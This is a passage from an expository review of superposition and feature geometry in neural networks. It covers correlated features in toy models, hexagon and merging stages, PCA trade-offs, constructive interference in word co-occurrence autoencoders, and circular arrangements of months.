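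Correlated values cause a different problem for PCA. If animals with more visible fur also tend to have more visible ears, and the two features have orthogonal directions and equal variances, then the principal components are the sum and difference of the features, however weak the correlation. PCA recovers individual features only if their values are uncorrelated and their variances differ clearly, and local non-superposition guarantees neither condition.

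The same ambiguity appears in work on real language models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of regions and fitted a ten-dimensional subspace to the variation within each. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, is closely related to running PCA separately in each region. Rotating the axes within a region leaves the fitted model unchanged, so they treat the whole subspace as the meaningful unit.

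Subspaces of this kind can still be useful. Shafran and colleagues tested whether their components could locate variables that Gemma-2-2B uses, by intervening on them and checking whether the output changed as it should. For the variable that points to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy was 80% with the full method and 39% with only the centers of the regions, so the variation inside the regions evidently carried that information. For an entity's continent, country or language, the centers alone did as well as the full method.

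Narrow groups of inputs also seem to need fewer dimensions than the whole. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, sorted into 256 clusters with a 16-dimensional PCA in each. Combining up to 16 of these local subspaces for each activation captured 84.0% of the variance in held-out data, compared with 74.5% for a single 256-dimensional PCA. Both methods could use at most 256 dimensions for any one activation, but the local method could choose different ones each time. This result is consistent with small sets of features that take turns being active, but it doesn't show whether the features within each cluster are orthogonal or overlap, because PCA measures how many dimensions the data fill and not the angles between features.

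PCA components for one narrow behavior can be hard to interpret. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined the top ten components for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, in three language models. The study looked up which words each component would make the model more likely to produce. One end of the components corresponded to words of analysis, such as "reasoning" and "rationale". The other end mixed words of agreement with fragments of programming code that had no clear connection to sycophancy. This mixture could come from noise, PCA's arbitrary choice of axes, or overlap between the underlying features, and the components alone are not enough to determine which.

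### What a test in a real network would need

In principle, a researcher could test the claim about angles by finding a narrow kind of input that activates many features at once, all with known directions, and comparing the angles among those features with the angles among matched random pairs.

The comparison with random pairs is essential. In the ten-dimensional toy model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.32 in size, so near-zero values within a correlated set stand out. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.016, so almost any two unrelated features look orthogonal. To show an effect of correlation there, the cosines of co-active features would have to be smaller in size than those of pairs with similar densities that seldom occur together. The formula for random directions can't replace these pairs, because directions in a trained network are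 not random.

Known feature directions are harder to obtain. Sparse autoencoders supply candidates, but Costa and Tolooshams found that the angles among latents that are active together depend on the autoencoder's design. Some designs favor orthogonality among co-active features, which is the property being tested. The autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, so its dictionary can contain closely aligned features as long as they are not active on the same input. Orthogonality among its co-active features would therefore be weak evidence that the network represents them orthogonally.

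Errors in the estimated directions can also hide the effect. Suppose two features are exactly orthogonal, and each estimated direction has cosine c with the true one but is otherwise random. The squared cosine between the two estimates then averages (1 − c⁴)/m, compared with 1/m for unrelated directions. At c = 0.9 the average is 34% of the value for unrelated directions, so the orthogonal pair still stands out. At c = 0.7 it is 76%, and the 45 pairs from a set of ten features would not be enough to reliably distinguish that from chance.

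The closest thing to such a test with known features uses natural text but a toy network. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths to store which words occur together in passages from Wikipedia, so each word is a feature with a known direction. As the width grew, the directions for the twelve months became closer to orthogonal. At one width, the months had lost their ordered arrangement but the first ten Roman numerals still had theirs. The shrinking overlap among the months is weak evidence by itself, since random directions also overlap less in a wider layer. The contrast between the two groups is more informative because both were in the same network at the same width. It suggests that a network can have room to separate one correlated group and not another.

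A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures these angles in a trained language model with known features and matched pairs. A null result from such a study would need careful interpretation, because training may have little to gain by making the features more orthogonal than chance. With ten co-active features in 1,000 dimensions, for example, random directions distort each reading by only about 4% of the feature's variance. The theory makes a sharper prediction when the number of co-active features approaches the width of the layer, so a test would be most useful there.

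## Adjacent placement and merging when room runs out

Two perpendicular axes in a plane have room for four features. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent six features in a plane, grouped into three correlated pairs. When the features were sparse, their directions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair side by side.

Partners in a hexagon are 60 degrees apart, so they interfere positively. Six features can be divided into pairs in 15 ways, and only two of them place every pair side by side on a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement in several trained models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance initialization.

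### Why partners sit side by side

A short calculation shows what the arrangement achieves. (It is an illustration, as are the other calculations in this section unless a paper is named.) Suppose only one pair is active, with values x₁ and x₂, and all directions have length 1. The hexagon has one outsider next to each partner. The outsider next to the first partner is at 60 degrees to it and 120 degrees to the second, so it receives

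x₁/2 − x₂/2 = (x₁ − x₂)/2.

The outsider on the other side receives (x₂ − x₁)/2. At most one of these leaks is positive, and it is small when the two values are similar. The remaining two outsiders receive only negative interference, which the ReLU removes.

Other placements lose this advantage. An outside feature placed between the two partners would receive (x₁ + x₂)/2, where the two terms don't cancel. If the partners were opposite each other, they would cancel each other's readings.

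Placing partners side by side distorts their readings, because each partner adds half its value to the other's reading. With directions of length 1 and no biases, the squared error averages 0.208 each time a pair is active. Merging each pair into one direction and placing the three merged directions 120 degrees apart reduces this error to 1/12, or about 0.083.

The hexagon becomes competitive once the directions are shorter. With a squared length of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1, the output for the first partner is

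ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.1).

The partner's contribution now makes up for the shorter direction. The error falls to about 0.042 per activation, half that of the merged arrangement. About 0.033 of it comes from the partners' own readings and the rest from interference with features outside the pair. The best regular hexagon has an error of about 0.039, so these round numbers are close to the optimum.

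For example, if x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the hexagon outputs 0.50 and 0.38, plus a false reading of 0.02 for one feature outside the pair. Merged directions output 0.45 for both, so only the hexagon shows which feature is stronger.

### Whether independent features also form a hexagon

Elhage and colleagues remark that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. The calculation suggests that this would be harder because a sparse independent feature is usually active alone, so it leaks half its value onto each neighbor with no partner active to cancel either leak. Removing the leaks takes a much larger negative bias than the −0.1 used above, as it did in the earlier hexagon of mutually exclusive features.

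Experiments with independent features often end in a pentagon. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model with 10,000 features of density 0.001 and two hidden dimensions. With enough training data, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest.

When exactly one of six features is active, a hexagon has lower loss than a pentagon, as an earlier section reported. Yet Chen and colleagues never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they say it may happen with low probability at each step. In *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, a blog post by the independent researcher Shreyans Jain, six independent features formed a pentagon from some random starting weights and a hexagon from others. For one pentagon run, Jain replaced the starting weights of the feature that the network had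 failed to learn with weights from a hexagon run, and training then produced a hexagon.

This experiment is small, but together with Chen and colleagues' loss values it makes the remark by Elhage and colleagues look too strong. Independent features can form a hexagon, although training often fails to produce one. Which features are adjacent is therefore better evidence for an effect of correlation than the hexagon itself, since independent features have no correlated partners to be placed beside.

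### What merging keeps and what it loses

If the network has only one direction for two correlated features a and b, it represents their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and ignores the second, (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues call this "collapse". They describe the first component as a sparse variable with more impact on the loss than either feature alone.

When the pair is active, always outputting zero gives an average error of 2/3, and merging the two features into a single direction gives 1/12. Merging therefore removes seven eighths of the error, while dedicating the direction to one feature removes half.

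Merging destroys the information about how the combined value is divided between the two features. The values (0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.45, 0.45) all produce the same activation, so no decoder can tell them apart. If the features are fur and ears in Elhage and colleagues' idealized image classifier, the network can still detect an animal and measure the combined strength of the two features, but it can't tell an image with much fur and little ear from the reverse.

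The combined variable is zero whenever the pair is inactive, so it is as sparse as the original features and can itself go into superposition. For example, three merged pairs in a plane still make three directions in two dimensions, and the network still needs the ReLU to separate them. The same network can therefore have merging within pairs and superposition between them.

### The stages as density rises

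Elhage and colleagues varied the density of the three pairs and reported these stages, with approximate boundaries:

| Density p | Arrangement in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | The most PCA-like solution |

They gave no stage for densities between 0.2 and 0.25.

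Density matters even though each pair behaves the same way whenever it is active. Denser pairs are more often active at the same time, and the hexagon reconstructs such inputs poorly. Suppose two pairs are active and all four values are 0.5. With the lengths and bias used above, the hexagon outputs 0.5 for the two features in the middle of the group and zero for the two on the outside, giving a squared error of 0.5. Three merged directions at 120 degrees output 0.25 for all four features, giving a squared error of 0.25.

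To see how this could produce a sequence of stages, we can compare three fixed arrangements. The first is the hexagon. The second is a square of four directions, in which one pair has two directions at right angles and the other two pairs are merged. Each merged direction is opposite one feature of the separate pair. In the third, all pairs are merged, with two merged directions opposite each other and the third perpendicular to them. The table gives the average squared error:

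| Arrangement | One pair active | Two pairs active | Three pairs active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 0.042 | 0.52 | 1.31 |
| Square, two pairs merged | 0.056 | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| All pairs merged | 0.083 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The order reverses when more than one pair is active. If we weight the columns by how often each case occurs, the hexagon has the lowest loss up to a density of about 0.12, the square has the lowest from about 0.12 to about 0.34, and the fully merged arrangement has the lowest above that.

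These boundaries don't match the reported ones, and the comparison leaves out the stage with one merged pair. It also holds fixed the lengths and biases, which a trained network can adjust at every density. But it reproduces the order of the stages using only the rising frequency of inputs with several active pairs.

The reported boundaries apply to one small setup, with equally important features, uniformly distributed values and two hidden dimensions. There is no general formula for them. *The Persian Rug* (2024) solves the toy model analytically for large numbers of features but leaves correlated data to future work. It suggests starting with data whose correlations follow a sparse graph, where each feature is linked to only a few others. Separate correlated pairs would be about the simplest case.

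### PCA and superposition as a trade-off

Elhage and colleagues took the stages as a hint that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies that trade off. They suggest that PCA becomes better as features become more correlated, and superposition becomes better as features become sparser. Features that are both sparse and correlated lead to mixtures of the two, as in the networks that merged some pairs but not others.

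The experiment varied density, so it directly supports the part about sparsity. It provides less evidence about correlation, because partners were always active together and their values when active were always independent. The ordinary correlation coefficient between partners fell as density rose, from 0.74 at p = 0.05 to 0.60 at p = 0.5, while the networks merged more pairs. An increase in correlation therefore can't explain the stages.

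There is still a good argument that correlation favors merging. Suppose the partners' values, when active, have correlation ρ. Merging then adds an error of (1 − ρ)/12 each time a pair is active. In the experiment ρ was zero, which gives the 0.083 in the table. As ρ approaches 1, the partners' values differ less, so separate directions help less. A test could vary ρ at a fixed density, and pairs should merge at lower densities when their values agree more closely.

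The data also determine how closely the dense solution can resemble PCA. The variance of a pair's sum is 7 − 6p times that of its difference, a ratio of 6.7 at p = 0.05, 4 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it discards the differences at any density below 1. However, the three sums have equal variances, so with only two dimensions, the variances don't determine which combination of sums PCA keeps. It could keep two sums and drop the third, or keep two mixtures of all three.

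Prieto and colleagues point out that all principal components of the 2022 data carry significant variance, so PCA puts correlated partners on indistinguishable points. The link between PCA and merging therefore comes partly from the setup. In text data, where a few components carry much of the variance, PCA-like solutions can keep related words distinct, as the next section explains.

### Merging compared with dropping features

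A network that runs out of room could also drop some features. With three correlated pairs in a plane, it could drop one pair and represent the other four features as two antipodal pairs. Either of the remaining correlated pairs would then have no error when active alone. But the dropped pair would have an error of 2/3 each time it was active, so the average error over the three pairs would be 0.22, more than twice the error from merging all three.

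Merging two sparse independent features is hardly better than dropping one, as the earlier two-feature calculation showed. The features have little in common for a shared direction to preserve.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained much larger toy models on 10,000 independent, equally important features, of which an average of 50 were active at a time (p = 0.005). In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they all had identical statistics. Some were represented by directions of substantial and nearly equal length, and the rest had directions of almost zero length. As the width increased, more features joined the represented group, until every feature had a direction of similar length.

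The width at which this happens grows roughly as np log(1/p), which is the average number of active features times a logarithmic factor. Even the narrow networks were in superposition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions. When features differed in frequency, the networks were more likely to represent the more frequent ones.

Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing the loss from leaving a feature out with the loss from representing it. The first is the same at any width, while the second is higher in a narrow network, where interference is stronger. Below a certain width, the network does better by leaving some features out and reducing the interference among the rest. Correlated features can also merge, which reduces the number of directions while keeping most of the signal.

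In the weights, a dropped feature has a direction of nearly zero length, while two merged features have directions of substantial length with a cosine near 1. A researcher who counts features with long directions would therefore count a merged pair as two represented features, although the network keeps only one number for them.

### From merged features to an octahedron during training

Merging can also be a temporary stage. Elhage and colleagues tracked the training of one of the networks that represented two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions and ended with an octahedron. The loss curve showed distinct periods, each corresponding to a change in the geometry of the feature directions.

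The network first learned a linear solution like that of PCA. The directions then split apart, and the network learned a better, nonlinear solution, the octahedron in which opposite corners belong to different sets.

The difference in variance may explain why the PCA-like solution comes first. At p = 0.1, the combined value of a set of three has about nine times the variance of any independent difference between its members, so a network can reduce its loss most quickly by learning one combined direction per set. Reviewing earlier work, Chen and colleagues note that deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU, learn the components with larger singular values first. Singular values here measure each component's strength, so the same tendency would make the common part of each set appear before the differences.

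In the octahedron, the three corners that belong to one set form a triangular face, and the other set's corners form the opposite face. The sums of the two sets point in opposite directions along the line through the centers of these faces. If the three directions in each set moved together until they merged, they would end up on this line. Splitting them again, until the three in each set are at right angles to each other, recovers the octahedron. The octahedron is also called a triangular antiprism because it consists of two parallel triangles, one rotated by 60 degrees relative to the other.

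In the middle of training, other runs either went directly towards the antiprism or organized features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which arrangement the network is closest to when the preceding stage ends.

Elhage and colleagues connect the run to two earlier findings. Hu, Xiao and colleagues found in 2020 that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation early in training. The toy data do not precisely satisfy the conditions of their theorem, but Elhage and colleagues think the same basic mechanism is probably at work. In 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied hierarchical features in data generated by a similar process. The vectors for related items also split during training in their networks. Saxe and colleagues analyzed the order of the branching, while the toy experiment shows the angles. Elhage and colleagues expect that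 the earlier analysis could be extended to their case, but they did not do so.

Merging can be interpreted as learning a feature hierarchy only partway. A network can learn that an input contains an animal before it learns to distinguish the animal's features. Whether it ever learns to distinguish them depends on the available dimensions, the density of the features and how long training continues.

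### Optimization failures

A merged pair in a trained network may be either a temporary stage or the best available arrangement. In the hexagon experiment, some networks merged a correlated pair, which Elhage and colleagues attributed to a failure of optimization. At higher densities, they treated the same outcome as the best available arrangement.

A merged arrangement is a failure of training if another arrangement of the same network on the same data has a lower loss. Showing that no better arrangement exists is harder. Elhage and colleagues warn that models with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train than models with three. When they varied the density of a single feature, they had to train each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss to get clean results. Henighan and colleagues likewise found that results were much more consistent when models had more than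 three hidden dimensions.

This matters most for the density boundaries, where two arrangements have almost the same loss and a small difference in starting weights could decide which one training reaches. The broad progression from a hexagon to merged pairs is more certain, because comparing losses supports it independently of any particular run.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI published replications of many of the paper's basic results, but the experiments they list do not include the ones on correlated features.

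## Helpful interference in models trained on word co-occurrences

In the hexagon, each partner's interference supplied part of the other's reading, but the network put partners side by side only because a plane had no room to put them at right angles. Prieto and colleagues argue that this kind of help is common in realistic data. They call it constructive interference, meaning that other active features move a reading towards the correct value instead of away from it. In their networks it produces shapes that never appeared in the 2022 toy models, such as the months arranged in a circle.

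Others had noticed these shapes before. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post, argued that superposition alone doesn't explain where feature directions lie, citing circular arrangements of the days of the week and the rich structure in two-dimensional maps of features. One commenter replied that the full set of correlations between features is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves, so specifying the correlations already specifies the interesting part. The experiments of Prieto and colleagues bear directly on that reply because they take the correlations from real text and show which of them a network reproduces in its directions, and under what conditions.

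### The data

The setting is called Bag-of-Words Superposition. A bag of words lists which words a text contains and ignores their order and how often each appears. Prieto and colleagues split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, into records (lines or paragraphs). They keep the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other very common words. Each sample is a vector of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for each word that appears in a block of 20 consecutive records. The dataset has about 1.6 million training samples and 180,000 validation samples.

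The network is the ReLU output model from the first section, with n = 10,000 and m usually between 200 and 1,000. Each word is a feature with a known direction, which is the main advantage over studying a language model.

The data differ from the 2022 data in several ways that matter later. Features are only ever 0 or 1. Some words are far more frequent than others. Correlations come in degrees, whereas the features of a 2022 correlated set always switched on together and were independent of everything else. And frequent words are not very sparse. If a word appears in 1% of records and its appearances are independent, it appears in 18% of blocks of 20. (This calculation is an illustration, as are the others in this section unless a paper is named.)

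The blocks also overlap, so neighboring samples share 19 of their 20 records. If the data was split randomly into training and validation sets, the validation samples are far from independent of the training samples. A replication on a second corpus used non-overlapping blocks and found the same kinds of shapes, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the shapes.

### How interference can carry the signal

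The earlier formula for a restored value had two main parts, the signal ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ and the interference from all other features. Call the interference Iᵢ, and consider the network without its ReLU. With the best bias, such a network works on deviations from the average, so let xᵢ stand for how far feature i is above or below its mean. Then

x′ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Iᵢ.

If eᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the error that remains, rearranging gives

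Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ − eᵢ.

The best linear network projects the data onto the first m principal components. Now suppose the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, which means that the data vary in at most m independent directions. The projection then leaves every input unchanged, all errors are zero, and

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ.

The interference is now proportional to the feature's own value. It supplies exactly the part that the shortened direction leaves out.

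Suppose the values of twelve months follow a smooth yearly wave, so that each month's deviation from its average is the cosine of its angular distance from the peak, at 30 degrees per month. These data vary in only two independent directions, and the best linear network places the months evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. When the peak is in January, January's deviation is 1, but its own signal contributes only 0.17. February and December contribute 0.125 each. July contributes another 0.17 because it is far below its average and its direction is opposite January's, and the two negatives multiply to a positive. The contributions of all twelve months add up to 1.

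Real text never meets the condition exactly, since every word varies a little in its own way. Prieto and colleagues argue that a small number of components often approximates it well. The error eᵢ comes from the components that the network discards and can produce false readings for absent words. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false readings. The two mechanisms can therefore work together in one network, with the directions turning most of the interference into signal and the ReLU filtering the rest.

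### The effect of weight decay and narrow layers

Training often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough. Weight decay acts roughly as a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and the two mechanisms require very different sums.

A network that relies on filtering needs feature directions of length about 1, because nothing else supplies the signal. If it represents all n features, its squared weights add up to about n. In the linear solution, WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions, with m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the squared weights add up to exactly m. With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, the linear solution's total is a tenth of the filtering solution's, and the difference grows as the layer gets narrower.

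This compares two ideal endpoints. A filtering network can also lower its penalty by dropping features, since only the features it keeps add to its squared weights. If it kept two features per dimension, the limit from the second section, its squared weights would add up to 2m, twice the projection's total, however large n is. The penalty still favors the projection, but by less than the ratio of n to m suggests.

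Narrow layers also favor shared directions, independently of weight decay. If a layer can filter only a small fraction of the features, shared directions are the most efficient way to retain some information about the rest.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues define the distinction using R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder explains. A feature in superposition is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. It is in non-linear superposition if some decoder reaches that level but no linear one does. The two sparse binary features that Shi and colleagues store in one dimension are in non-linear superposition.

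The definition limits what linear superposition can achieve. No linear decoder that reads m numbers can explain more variance than the first m principal components contain. If the features are uncorrelated and scaled to the same variance, each component contains one feature's worth of variance, so the R² values of all features add up to at most m. Requiring an R² of 0.98 for each feature therefore allows barely more than one feature per dimension. A linear decoder can exceed this only if the features are correlated, and then the extra features are largely predictable from the others. Non-linear superposition can store extra features even when they are unrelated to the others.

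### Twelve features in a ring

The simplest experiment uses twelve artificial features that stand for the months, arranged in a ring. Prieto and colleagues pick a month, add a little noise to its position, and switch on each feature with a probability that falls with distance from that position around the ring. They then train networks of different widths with and without the ReLU.

As noted earlier, the ReLU network switches from a circle to antipodal pairs at m = 6. The paper describes this change but doesn't derive the number. A likely reason is that six axes have twelve ends, one for each feature.

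We can check this with the paper's default settings for its synthetic data, ignoring the blur. Each feature is then active on about 36% of inputs, which is dense. But months on opposite sides of the ring are active together on only 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% for independent features of that density, so they are close to mutually exclusive. The table compares the average squared error of PCA with that of a network that stores opposite months on shared axes and outputs the average value for any feature that doesn't fit.

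| Dimensions (m) | PCA | Opposite months paired, the rest dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

At six dimensions, the paired arrangement's error falls sharply because it no longer has to drop anything. At five dimensions, the two arrangements have nearly equal error, and a ReLU would improve the PCA arrangement somewhat by removing negative outputs. It is therefore not surprising that the trained network still formed a circle at five dimensions.

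The circle appears even though the calculation shows that the exact condition in the derivation doesn't hold here. Each feature is drawn separately once the position is fixed, so each has some variation of its own, and two dimensions capture only about 65% of the variance.

Data generated from a figure of eight or a sphere gave similar results. In layers with two or three dimensions, the overlaps in the linear and ReLU networks looked alike. In wider layers, such as m = 8, the ReLU networks had only a few strong overlaps, which suggests filtering.

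### The circle of months in real text

In WikiText, January appears with February and December more often than with August. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the twelve month columns of the data, the months formed a circle in calendar order. PCA on the twelve month directions learned by a ReLU network with m = 1,000 also gave a circle.

The reason is a standard fact about matrices. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal components are waves around the calendar. The wave that rises and falls once a year usually accounts for the most variance, and it comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine. The months lie on a circle when plotted on those two components.

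Two other papers from 2026 support this. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that this symmetry determines the arrangement in word-embedding models, which represent each word by a vector learned from its co-occurrences. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) factorizes a table of month co-occurrences from text8, another sample of Wikipedia. The first two components form a circle that the months go around once a year, with eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two form a circle that they go around twice a year, with eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76. Perfect symmetry would make the eigenvalues within each pair equal, so real text is only approximately symmetric. The second circle may be related to a pattern in Prieto and colleagues' own network, where the months ripple up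 and down along a third component instead of lying flat.

The word "may" complicated the same study because it is mostly a verb. It occurs 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as the other months. Keeping only the 3,129 uses near a digit or another month raised the paper's cosine score for predicting the months' positions from 0.90 to 0.96. Even slight ambiguity in what counts as a feature can therefore distort its apparent geometry.

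Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle remained at moderate embedding dimension. This complicates the simplest version of the explanation, because the months are then mutually exclusive within sentences, and the rule from the toy models would suggest opposite directions, though these word-embedding models were not ReLU autoencoders. Karkada and colleagues attribute the result to an underlying variable that controls the co-occurrences, which for months is presumably the time of year. Words like "snow" and "Christmas" would still connect December to January. The arrangement of a group of features can therefore depend on correlations with words outside the group, and a table of correlations within the group may not predict it.

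Prieto and colleagues' circle of months also includes seasonal words. "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months with which they occur, so "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas". When a passage mentions all twelve months, as a rainfall table might, their directions nearly cancel because they are spread around the circle. The list therefore adds almost nothing to the reading for "Christmas" and doesn't cause a false positive.

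To check that the months are in linear superposition, Prieto and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover them. It reached an R² of 0.98, although no two months were orthogonal. This meets their definition, but it is limited evidence for constructive interference. Twelve overlapping directions easily fit in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, and as long as none is a linear combination of the others, a linear decoder with its own reading directions can separate them perfectly if no other word interferes. Shi and colleagues note that the definition can hold for a set with no more features than dimensions. The score shows that the months can be decoded despite the other words, but not that decoding them depends on constructive interference between the months.

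### Clusters of related words

To view the vocabulary as a whole, Prieto and colleagues used UMAP, a method that places high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping close neighbors close where possible. They colored 4,000 frequent words by category. A language model proposed the categories, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

At m = 200, the words formed clear clusters of verbs, proper names, sports and other categories. At m = 800 the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. Networks with weight decay kept visible clusters in wider layers than those without it, which agrees with the argument about squared weights. That argument isn't needed to explain the clusters at m = 200, since narrow networks formed them without weight decay.

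Maps of this kind can exaggerate clusters or create false ones. The same clusters also appeared with two other mapping methods, t-SNE and PaCMAP, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of one method. But the comparison between widths relies on how the maps look. A measure computed in the original space, such as the average cosine similarity within and between categories, would be stronger evidence.

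Words that the network stores badly also cluster by meaning. Prieto and colleagues found this among words with an R² below 0.3. In the 200-dimensional network, science words formed subgroups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although many words in such clusters were only partly recoverable. These clusters form because a network with little room projects a rare word onto directions it already uses for the words that usually appear with it. The rare word's position then reflects which words it appears with, but the network loses most of the information about whether the word itself is present. Finding a word's direction near those of related words therefore doesn't show that the network can tell them apart.

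### "Beatles" and "Christmas"

The most direct evidence that interference helps comes from Prieto and colleagues, who compared the network's output for a word presented alone with its output for the same word in real passages. If interference were only noise, the output would be most accurate when the word appeared alone.

For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was close to zero when the word was alone and above 0.5 on validation text. Reconstruction was better in context than alone in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles" and 81% of those that contained "Christmas". Alone, "Christmas" gave an output of 0.2 instead of 1, and in context, words such as "December" and "Day" supplied much of the rest. The air pressure unit "mbar" was reconstructed better in context in every sample that contained it, with help from "barometric" and "inHg", another pressure unit.

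The 81% figure covers only passages that contain the word. Context that raises a reading when the word is present will also raise it when the word is absent. A network that always guessed "Beatles" from "Lennon" would score well on this measure. The R² values are better evidence because they include passages with and without the word.

The ReLU and the bias keep these false readings down, but the bias also weakens the reading of a word outside its usual context. Suppose that "Christmas" contributes 0.7 to its own reading, a typical December context adds 0.7, and the bias is −0.5. The word then reads as 0.9 in context, while the word alone or the context alone gives 0.2. Weakening the bias would raise the reading for the word alone, but it would also raise the false reading in December passages that don't mention Christmas. Since most mentions of Christmas come with the usual context, accepting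 a weak reading for the unusual ones can lower the total error.

These comparisons within one trained network show that it relies on context, but not how well it would have done with the same width and less overlap. It is fairly clear that less overlap would have made "Beatles" harder to recover, since a rare word that can't have its own dimension would mostly be lost without overlap. The effect on a more frequent word such as "Christmas" is less clear.

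### How much of the vocabulary is stored this way

In a network with m = 800, Prieto and colleagues tested every word against a threshold of 0.5. They found 4,073 words in non-linear superposition and 522, the most frequent ones, in linear superposition. The other 5,405 words presumably didn't reach the threshold with either kind of decoder.

So even on strongly correlated data, filtering accounted for about eight times as many recoverable words as the linear group contained. The linear group was also smaller than the number of dimensions. That many uncorrelated features could also reach an R² of 0.5, since 800 dimensions allow up to 1,600 of them to do so. Frequent words also have more variance, and PCA gives most of its capacity to high-variance features. Some of the 522 words may therefore be linearly readable because they have nearly a dimension each, and the count doesn't distinguish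 them from words that are readable with help from correlated words.

The classification also treats each word as a whole, but the examples above mix both mechanisms. "Beatles" gets its signal largely from context and still needs the ReLU to suppress false readings, so it could be in non-linear superposition and also benefit from constructive interference.

Frequency also affects when a group loses its shape. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the months stopped forming a circle before the Roman numerals lost their order because months are more common. More frequent features contribute more to the loss, so a network reduces the loss more by separating them.

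Another experiment varied the block size. With larger blocks, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear probe could reproduce more of the ReLU network's reconstruction. The theory predicts this if larger blocks strengthen the shared structure. But larger blocks also contain more words, so the features are denser, and ReLU networks behave more like PCA when features are dense, even if they are independent. To separate the two effects, one could shuffle each word's appearances across blocks, which would keep its frequency but remove its correlations with other words.

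### Replications

On OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, Prieto and colleagues again used 10,000 words, this time with blocks of ten records. They found clusters by meaning and a circle of calendar words in both the data and the learned directions. (The text describes months, and the figure's caption describes days of the week.)

They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. At each position it had to output which words had already appeared in the passage. It also developed clusters and an ordered circle of months, so the shapes don't depend on the simple autoencoder. They may still depend on the task, because listing the words that have occurred is another form of the bag-of-words problem, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next word.

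### Shapes that co-occurrence cannot explain

Some networks arrange features in a circle even though no two of the features are correlated. The standard example is a network trained to add numbers on a clock face. Prieto and colleagues explain these cases by distinguishing two kinds of feature.

A presence-coding feature records whether something is present, such as whether the current word is "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. The directions for "cat" and "dog" don't need to have any particular relation, so if they form a pattern, the likely causes are correlation between the features and too few dimensions to give every feature its own orthogonal direction.

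A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear decoder can read from the activations, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. If a network represents latitude and longitude as two directions, plotting cities along them gives a map. This map comes from the values themselves and would look the same without superposition.

They trained two networks that co-occurrence could not affect, because each pair of inputs appeared only once across training and validation. One network learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. The other received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to choose which of eight compass directions related them.

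For the cities, linear probes trained on some of them predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. To test whether the networks used these values, Prieto and colleagues removed either everything except the value-coding directions or only those directions:

| What remains of the embeddings | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
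| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The directions kept in the second row make up less than a tenth of the dimensions but preserve most of the accuracy. This is good evidence that both networks compute with these values. The addition result replicates earlier work by others.

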